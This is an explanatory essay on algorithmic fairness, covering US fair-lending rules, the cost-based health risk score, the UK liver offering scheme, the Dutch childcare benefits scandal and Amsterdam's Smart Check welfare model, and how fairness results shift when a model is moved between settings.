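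Keeping demographic data out of model building prevents many lenders from using the methods in the research literature. The reductions approach penalizes the same decision differently for different groups, and Hardt and colleagues' method uses thresholds that differ by group. Lenders that search more widely often use demographic data only to compare models after training. One engineer's firm did use a more modern method, generative adversarial networks, and found it much more effective than dropping variables. Black and colleagues disagree that the law forbids all use of demographic data in building a model, but as long as lenders believe it does, a weaker method will seem safer to them.

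### Examiners and lawsuits

Lenders review their models for bias mainly because regulators supervise them. In employment, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law usually waits for a worker to complain. Financial regulators can routinely examine a lender, whether or not they suspect discrimination, and can tell it to fix problems before anyone sues. A lawyer at one lender said that staff worried more about these examinations than about litigation, and that without the legal risk they would not review models at all. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and did not expect any until the law required it.

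Examiners did not tell lenders exactly how to test. Some lenders used that freedom to try better methods, while others did the minimum and concentrated on documents that would satisfy an examiner. A fixed tolerance for lost performance would help teams that now have to argue for every small loss. But a fixed list of methods might have stopped lenders from trying better ones.

The interviews are good evidence about procedures and motives but weaker evidence about results, because Black and colleagues did not measure how many people got loans as a result of the testing. They interviewed nobody at smaller lenders, and interviewees may have made their employers' practices sound better than they were.

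### A new rule for the same models

In April 2026 the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact liability, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B had recognised the test since 1977, but the CFPB stated that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, a neutral-looking criterion can still break the law if a lender uses it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

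Until 21 July, Regulation B could make the lender in the earlier example, which approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black ones, liable for that gap if it had no adequate justification or if a less discriminatory alternative would have met its business need. The regulation no longer applies that test to the same model. The lender still has a clear legal reason to review the model's inputs for proxies, but much less legal reason to calculate the adverse impact ratio or search for a less discriminatory alternative.

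The CFPB's rule does not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as doing so. The Fair Housing Act also still covers mortgages, and the CFPB accepts that the two laws differ on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). A bank may therefore have to justify a disparity in its home loans that the CFPB would ignore in its credit cards.

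The rule completed a change that had begun earlier. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Before amending the regulation, the CFPB had said in a memo that it would not assess lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. Examinations had been the main reason lenders tested for bias, so the memo may have mattered to them as much as the rule did. This is also a weakness of relying on supervision, because a new administration can reverse examiners' priorities without a vote in Congress.

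The CFPB expects the rule to reduce lenders' costs and thinks some customers may benefit from lower prices or faster applications. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, the CFPB also thinks other customers may have less legal protection or face greater barriers to credit, and it had no data to quantify the effects on lenders.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue that Congress modelled the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on *Griggs*, the employment case behind the disparate impact doctrine, and later rejected two bills that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The CFPB says the Act lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other laws.

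Dworkin's and Walzer's arguments both apply to this dispute. If fairness in lending were whatever the current regulation required, the lender's model would have become fairer when the regulation changed, even though no applicant's chances improved. Dworkin objected to this kind of result. The plaintiffs criticise the rule much as Walzer recommended, by appealing to a principle already in the law. Congress passed the Act to make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers". The CFPB decided that the Act's wording was clear enough that it did not need to consider this purpose.

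The rule remains in force because the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it while the case continues. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. Consumer Finance Monitor's lawyers think lower courts would probably uphold disparate impact claims but the Supreme Court might well reject them. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, which represents them.

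Lenders may cut back on testing before a court rules. The two companies in the first lawsuit say they have already lost work as lenders reorganise in response to the rule. The companies have an interest in saying so, but their account fits what lenders' staff told Black and colleagues about why lenders test.

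## What harm is done when purpose and procedure are ignored?

A lender tests its model against its own records, comparing approval rates between groups or predicted defaults with actual ones. A model can pass these tests and still do serious harm. It may accurately predict the recorded outcome when that outcome is a poor match for what the institution wants to achieve. Or the harm may come from how the institution treats the people it flags, who often don't know what information is being used against them and can't correct it.

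### Predicting cost instead of illness

The health-care model that used medical costs to measure need is the best-documented case of a wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores at a large American academic hospital. Health systems use such scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

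The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the patient's doctor got a prompt to consider enrolment. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but excluded race. It predicted the patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders rarely get, and could link them to the medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. They checked calibration twice, with different outcomes:

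E[cost | S = s, Black] ≈ E[cost | S = s, white]

E[illness | S = s, Black] > E[illness | S = s, white]

The model predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the following year and white patients $34,059. But its scores were a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

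Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, demands from work and children, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

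The best-known figure in Obermeyer and colleagues' paper, a rise in the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital could expect a new model to produce the same rise, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have and never gave a place to a sicker white patient from below the threshold.

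Obermeyer and colleagues ran a second experiment that better shows what a hospital could do. They trained three new models in the same way but on different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
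| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. The new model was better at finding ill patients, as the programme intended, though worse at finding expensive ones. Doctors' judgement had made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among people with similar scores.

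Several of the usual fairness criteria would have missed the problem, and one would have made it worse. Black patients were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the model selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Enforcing selection-rate parity would therefore have taken places away from Black patients. Calibration was a suitable criterion, but only when applied to illness. Its formula does not specify which outcome to use, so choosing one requires knowing what the programme is for.

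Given that knowledge, the repair was technical and fairly easy. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new target that combined health with cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is good evidence that unfair outcomes don't always call for reform of the whole institution, since the repair didn't require restructuring the hospital or even using a fairness method from the research literature.

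The 84% figure, though, describes predictions in the manufacturer's data, not places that patients received. When the paper appeared, the manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a future version. Press reports identified the company as Optum, part of UnitedHealth. New York regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it.

Like the old target, the new one assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most from the programme. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between chronic conditions and estimated benefit, which casts doubt on this assumption. Predicting illness may therefore make the allocation fairer to Black patients without directing help to the patients who would benefit most.

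### How a target gets chosen

The manufacturer could have chosen cost without being careless or prejudiced. Insurance claims record cost precisely, whereas health has many dimensions and no single measure. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a model trained to predict illness would have scored worse.

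*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to describe how the team decided what to predict. One project concerned car loans for people with poor credit. The client wanted to send dealers better sales leads, and the team had to define "better" as something it could predict from data. It considered predicting which customers a dealer would finance, but the available data were poorly suited to this, so it moved towards predicting credit scores instead.

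The two targets raise different ethical problems. A model of dealers' decisions may learn the dealers' prejudices, while a model of credit scores inherits whatever is unfair in credit scoring. But the team mainly wanted a target that it could predict and that the client would accept. Passi and Barocas found that people repeatedly negotiate how to formulate a problem and rarely consider ethics explicitly when they do. Their evidence comes from one company, so it can't establish how common this is. It does suggest that a fairness review of the finished model comes too late, because by then the most important decision looks like a technical detail.

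### Who gets the next liver?

The available data also shaped the score the UK uses to offer livers from deceased donors. The scheme began in March 2018 and replaced regional systems that ranked patients by the severity of their disease. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new system should increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available, the algorithm uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to estimate how much each person on the national list would gain from receiving it. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

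A scheme that counts years of life should, if anything, favour the young. But the score counts only the first five years:

benefit = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

T₁ is the number of years the patient would live with the liver, and T₀ the number without it. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 11. With survival capped at 5 years, the calculated gain is 2 years for the younger patient (5 − 3) and 4 for the older one (5 − 1), so the older patient gets the liver.

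The same thing happened with realistic data when researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit, whose disease severity did not differ by age on the older measures. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost identical (1,599 and 1,573 days), because most people in both groups live for most of the five years. Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 days for the younger.

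In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that the score therefore measures mostly need, although its supporters had recommended it for taking the benefit of a transplant into account. They also quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

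The dispute became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, called a similar claim about people under 40 incorrect. It said, in a reply that Narayanan and colleagues added to their article, that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures disprove the claim that young adults can't get a liver through the score, but showing that it ranks them fairly would require comparing them with older patients who were equally ill.

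The scheme has done some good. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a paper on its development, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years without any harm to survival after transplants. But the improvement has not held in every year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died within a year of joining the list or left it in that time because their condition had worsened. The share has since ranged from 6% to 12%.

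The score also predicted, implausibly, that patients with liver cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it, and for most of its first three years the scheme rarely offered cancer patients livers. Narayanan and colleagues think this may have happened because the developers built separate models for the two groups from different data. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the problem appeared only when somebody changed a patient's diagnosis and left everything else the same. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score in October 2022 to address this problem but kept the five-year cap.

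A formal review followed, and seven patient organisations responded in April 2025 with PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which asked for an independent review of the calculation, more weight on years of life beyond the fifth, and some consideration of patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing."

The draft review accepted much of this, according to *NLOS*, the response that the charity PSC Support published that September. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.) The draft recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, move to a need-based score that could include quality of life, give patients a tool for calculating their own priority, and introduce appeals. It also found that some changes agreed earlier had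 not taken effect after more than five years. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading that work, had co-written research criticising how the score treats age.

A better target would have prevented the unfairness that the cap caused, but removing the cap raises the question of how to treat older patients. In the example, counting every year of life would give the 30-year-old priority by 37 years to 11, and older patients with ordinary prospects would often lose to younger ones. Narayanan and colleagues suggest constraining the algorithm so that recipients' ages roughly match what society considers right. This is a normal use of constrained optimisation, but someone still has to decide what the age distribution should be. Cost plainly failed to measure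 the purpose of the hospital's programme, whereas people disagree about whether a liver should go to the person closest to death or the one with the most life ahead.

### When nobody can correct a mistake

Meredith had problems with the procedure as well as the target. She discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She learned how the score affected her from a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built.

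That case contains most of what lawyers mean by procedure: notice that a decision is coming, an explanation of it, a chance to correct the facts, and an appeal to someone who can change the result. These matter even when the target is good, because no set of 28 variables describes every patient. Hospitals can still choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, because the national score doesn't cover those livers. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients with the disease, because it has given doctors some room to offset these patients' disadvantage under the score and shorten their wait.

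The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage, and the risk model was only one of its causes. The Dutch tax office paid parents an advance towards childcare and settled the account later. Its officials read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the cost had to return the whole year's benefit. If childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000, a parent with receipts for all but €500 of the remaining €2,000 would owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019.

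Officials' own methods added to the harm. When an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency, it also treated the agency's customers as suspects and could stop their benefits before examining each family's case. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in one such investigation. Officials told parents who sent in documents that something was missing, but often didn't say what. Debt collectors refused normal payment plans to parents who couldn't repay if the tax office had labelled them as acting intentionally or with gross negligence. Officials often applied that label on weak evidence.

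The risk model was used at an earlier stage. From 2013 it scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official reviewing an application was not told why its score was high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

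The model influenced whom officials checked. The repayment rule, the decision to stop benefits for an agency's customers and the refusals of payment plans did not come from the model. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary inquiry's 2020 report, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax office and the courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law.

Compensation has been slow. The government promised each parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000, debt relief and payment for larger losses. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them, and many were still waiting for their full losses to be settled.

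Removing nationality from the model, or requiring equal false positive rates for citizens and non-citizens, would have spread the checks more evenly, which matters when a check can ruin a family. Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare model with similar aims. But the false positive rate would not have measured most of the injustice. The model was built to predict incorrect applications, so the parent with the missing €500 was a true positive. Even a perfectly accurate model with no gap between groups would have led officials to take €10,000 from that parent. A proportionate repayment rule, or a prompt hearing before an official who could restore the benefit, would have done much more good than any change to the model.

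### Hiring tests that nobody has shown to work

Hiring software has both problems. Its purpose is to find people who will do the job well, but the bias audits that Narayanan criticises don't check validity, or whether scores predict performance at work. Some products ask applicants to record answers to fixed questions for a computer to assess. Others have them play games, such as one that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon, which has no obvious connection to work in a shop or a call centre. Applicants who fail usually get no explanation they could challenge.

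A tool with no validity can pass almost every comparison between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 300 of each would do it well. A program that picks 100 men and 100 women at random will choose about 30 good workers from each group. The selection rate is 10% for both groups, and the true and false positive rates are about 10% for both. The program even satisfies predictive parity, since about 30% of its choices are right in each group. Comparing its choices with the full applicant pool shows that it does no better than chance, because 30% of all applicants would have done the job well. New York City's bias audit law doesn't require that comparison.

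One can sometimes show that a tool is invalid without any data on performance. Rhea and colleagues (2022) tested two products that infer personality from CVs and online profiles, and found that one often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text. In standard test theory, a score's reliability is its correlation with itself when the test is repeated, and its correlation with job performance cannot exceed the square root of that reliability. If scores from two runs on the same CVs correlate at 0.25, their correlation with performance is at most 0.5 and may well be zero.

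A better criterion would have prevented much of the harm here. An employer that refused to buy any tool without evidence of validity would reject the random program and have good reason to reject the CV reader. The employer would also need to choose the measure of performance carefully, because supervisors' ratings can reflect racial and gender bias. Using a tool that accurately predicts biased ratings would repeat the hospital's mistake.

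Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor suspect that employers don't demand this evidence because they don't much care. Traditional interviews are also poor at identifying good workers, so an employer may lose little by replacing them with arbitrary software. The software saves money and provides a legal defence. This explanation of employers' motives is a hypothesis, but an employer that wanted to know whether its tool worked could score every applicant for a year, hide the scores from the people making hiring decisions, and then compare them with how well the new staff did their jobs.

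## Do fairness results from testing hold in live use?

An employer that ran such a trial would know how well its tool had ranked one year's applicants. That result might not hold the next year if the applicants were different or managers rated new staff by a different standard. A fairness result, such as a gap in error rates, also describes particular people judged by particular staff at a particular time. The gap can grow, vanish or change direction when any of these change.

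### What can change after the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the test data and the live data. The population shifts when an office tests a model on people it has already investigated and then scores everyone who applies. Base rates may shift if a new rule is harder to follow. The labels shift if new investigators treat a missing document as an offence that their predecessors did not. Staff may also look harder at people the model has flagged, and so find more wrong with them.

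A change in base rates alone can break predictive parity, as it did in the earlier two-group example. The effect can be much larger when true cases are rare in live use. Suppose an office tests a model on past investigations, and half the cases in each group were worth investigating. The model flags 80% of those cases and 20% of the others. In live use only 10% of group A and 5% of group B are worth investigating, but the model's error rates stay exactly the same. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

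| | Either group, in the test | Group A, live | Group B, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 180 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 31% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | 10% | 18% | 19% |

The model still has error-rate parity, but a flag in group A is now nearly twice as likely to be correct as one in group B. Most flags in both groups are wrong, which probably matters more to the people investigated than the difference between the groups.

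Whether a criterion survives depends on which part of the data has shifted. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which a gap is sure to stay the same. If X stands for the model's inputs, the gap in selection rates cannot change as long as this distribution is the same in testing and in use:

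P(X | G)

The gaps in error rates cannot change as long as this one is the same:

P(X | Y, G)

The example meets the condition for error rates because the only change is that there are fewer people worth investigating. The model's data on such people follows the same patterns as before. Real shifts usually involve other changes too.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening of benefit applications. At the time, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected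 savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by MIT Technology Review.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that lets people see how it reached a score. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, also lists income and housing situation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

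The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, found two problems with these records. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so any prejudice among past investigators could have entered the training data.

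In late 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other members of the public. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It objected that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed age and some other inputs but carried on with the project, although the council's members had mainly objected to building a model at all.

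### Choosing a criterion

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so they should burden each group equally. It rejected predictive parity because that criterion focused too much on the efficiency of the model's flags.

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's general guide for developers, distinguishes this measure from the false positive rate and calls it "group-size adjusted false positives". One practical advantage of the measure, according to the guide, is that an office needs to know only how many people are in each group and which flags were wrong. To calculate the false positive rate, the office must also know how many unflagged people were innocent, which it can't be sure of without checking them.

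### The first results

The city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

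Lighthouse Reports calculated four criteria for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged (selection-rate parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (predictive parity) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on every measure except predictive parity, since flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Lighthouse Reports sometimes writes "false positive rate" when it means the share of the whole group that was wrongly flagged. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged across the whole group, but 70% more likely among people who were not worth investigating.

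The gap in false positive share looks smaller because of the base rates. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of the group who were not worth investigating, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. The other 47% and 60% were true cases, far more than the 7% that caseworkers usually flagged. If only 7% of each group had been true cases and the false positive rates had stayed the same, the false positive shares would have been 24% and 41%. The city had picked a criterion that depends on the base rate and measured it on data where the base rate was unusually high.

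### Reweighting the records

The developers then corrected the model for nationality by reweighting its training records. A hypothetical set of 200 records shows how to calculate the weights.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
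| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

The developer sorts the records by nationality and outcome, then works out how many would fall in each category if the two were unrelated, which here is 50. Each record's weight is this number divided by the actual number in its category. The developer then retrains the model with these weights, so a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.25 counts for a quarter more than a mistake on a record with a weight of 1. Nationality is not an input to the model, but inputs correlated with nationality become less useful for predicting the outcome. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as the weights in this example.

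On the earlier applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

The gap in predictive parity widened, as expected from the impossibility theorems. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

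### The pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on live applications between April and August 2023, though Lighthouse Reports says the pilot began in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. One enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third employee made the final decision.

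The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also increased the number of investigations, while its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting fewer false positives than under the old method and calling the bias analysis inconclusive. The two accounts of the false positives conflict, since more flags with the same accuracy mean more wrong flags, but they may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports understood that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would have left nothing to compare it with at the time. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications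 alongside the model.

The gap between men and women can reasonably be called "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. If the model treated men and women alike, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been more or less convincing, but a pilot of this size could easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that didn't exist.

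### Why did the bias reverse?

The model flagged too many applicants because its scores were too high for ordinary cases. The developers had trained it on records in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain, and lower base rates don't account for it. If the false positive share after reweighting was 15% in both groups, on data where 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were true cases, then the false positive rates were about 28% and 37%. If the base rate fell to 7% in both groups and nothing else changed, the false positive shares would become 26% and 35%. The old bias against non-Dutch applicants would have returned, but the pilot found bias against Dutch applicants instead.

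Something else must have changed too. The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways that affected the inputs, or the staff who judged the flagged applications may have applied a different standard. Some of the reversal may also have been due to chance. These explanations call for different remedies. A developer could retrain the model for a new population, but if the staff had changed their standard, retraining would only teach the model the new standard.

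### The decision to stop

De Zwart recommended in early November 2023 that the city abandon Smart Check. He argued that it would always risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The project's managers wanted to keep testing for about another 12 months. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

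Stopping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that going back was also a choice, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to the caseworkers too. He has a point, because the city held the model to a standard that its existing process had already failed, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. But supporters of a new system for investigating poor people should at least have to show that it is better than the caseworkers, and the pilot had not shown this.

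Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

All the figures for Smart Check need some caution. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists could not otherwise have tested the system, but they had to trust the city's totals. They found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. However, the city could not recreate its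 original split of the data into training and test sets, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood only separately, so they can't be used to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

### Moving a model to another hospital

Medical researchers can study distribution shift more closely because they can run one model on records from several hospitals. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from clinics in two American states. On other American patients, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, a gap small enough that one could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 patients in Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

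They then tested which parts of the data had changed and found that all of them had, so none of the conditions that would guarantee a stable gap held. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the American patients. Even among people of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one country than in the other. The photographs also differed. For one type of growth in older women, for example, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

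Their second experiment moved a model from general to cardiac intensive care units within a single Boston hospital. The model predicted whether a patient would stay more than three days. Its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both kinds of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units. A hospital that compared only the size of the gap would have missed this reversal.

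Schrouff and colleagues also adjusted the model's outputs to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but the same adjustment increased the gap in the cardiac units to 11.4 points, because their pattern of errors was different. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, although nobody has shown that it did.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a general pattern by testing whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from other parts of the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. They made this comparison for 16 combinations of four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients.

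In five of the 16 combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. In the other eight it was stronger, and for one of these, the gap between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, it was almost perfect, at 0.98. So fairness results sometimes transfer. Overall accuracy transferred well in every combination, so a hospital can't infer from a model's good accuracy at a new site that the model is still fair there.

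Yang and colleagues also split the new gap into its parts. For two groups, it is:

new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

In one case, researchers trained a model at Stanford to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong and then used it in Boston. A false positive here is a sick person whom the model classifies as healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates for men and women differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Improving the model's performance on women in Boston would therefore do more good than any further correction at Stanford.

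A developer who has only local data can still choose a model that is more likely to be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among models with acceptable accuracy, over 42 combinations of site, task and patient group. Choosing the model whose internal workings contained the least information about age, sex or race led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. A likely reason is that a model can use such information as a shortcut, and a shortcut that works in one hospital may cause errors in another. The approach has limits, because sex is a cause of some differences in disease, and a model that ignored it would make worse predictions about breast cancer.

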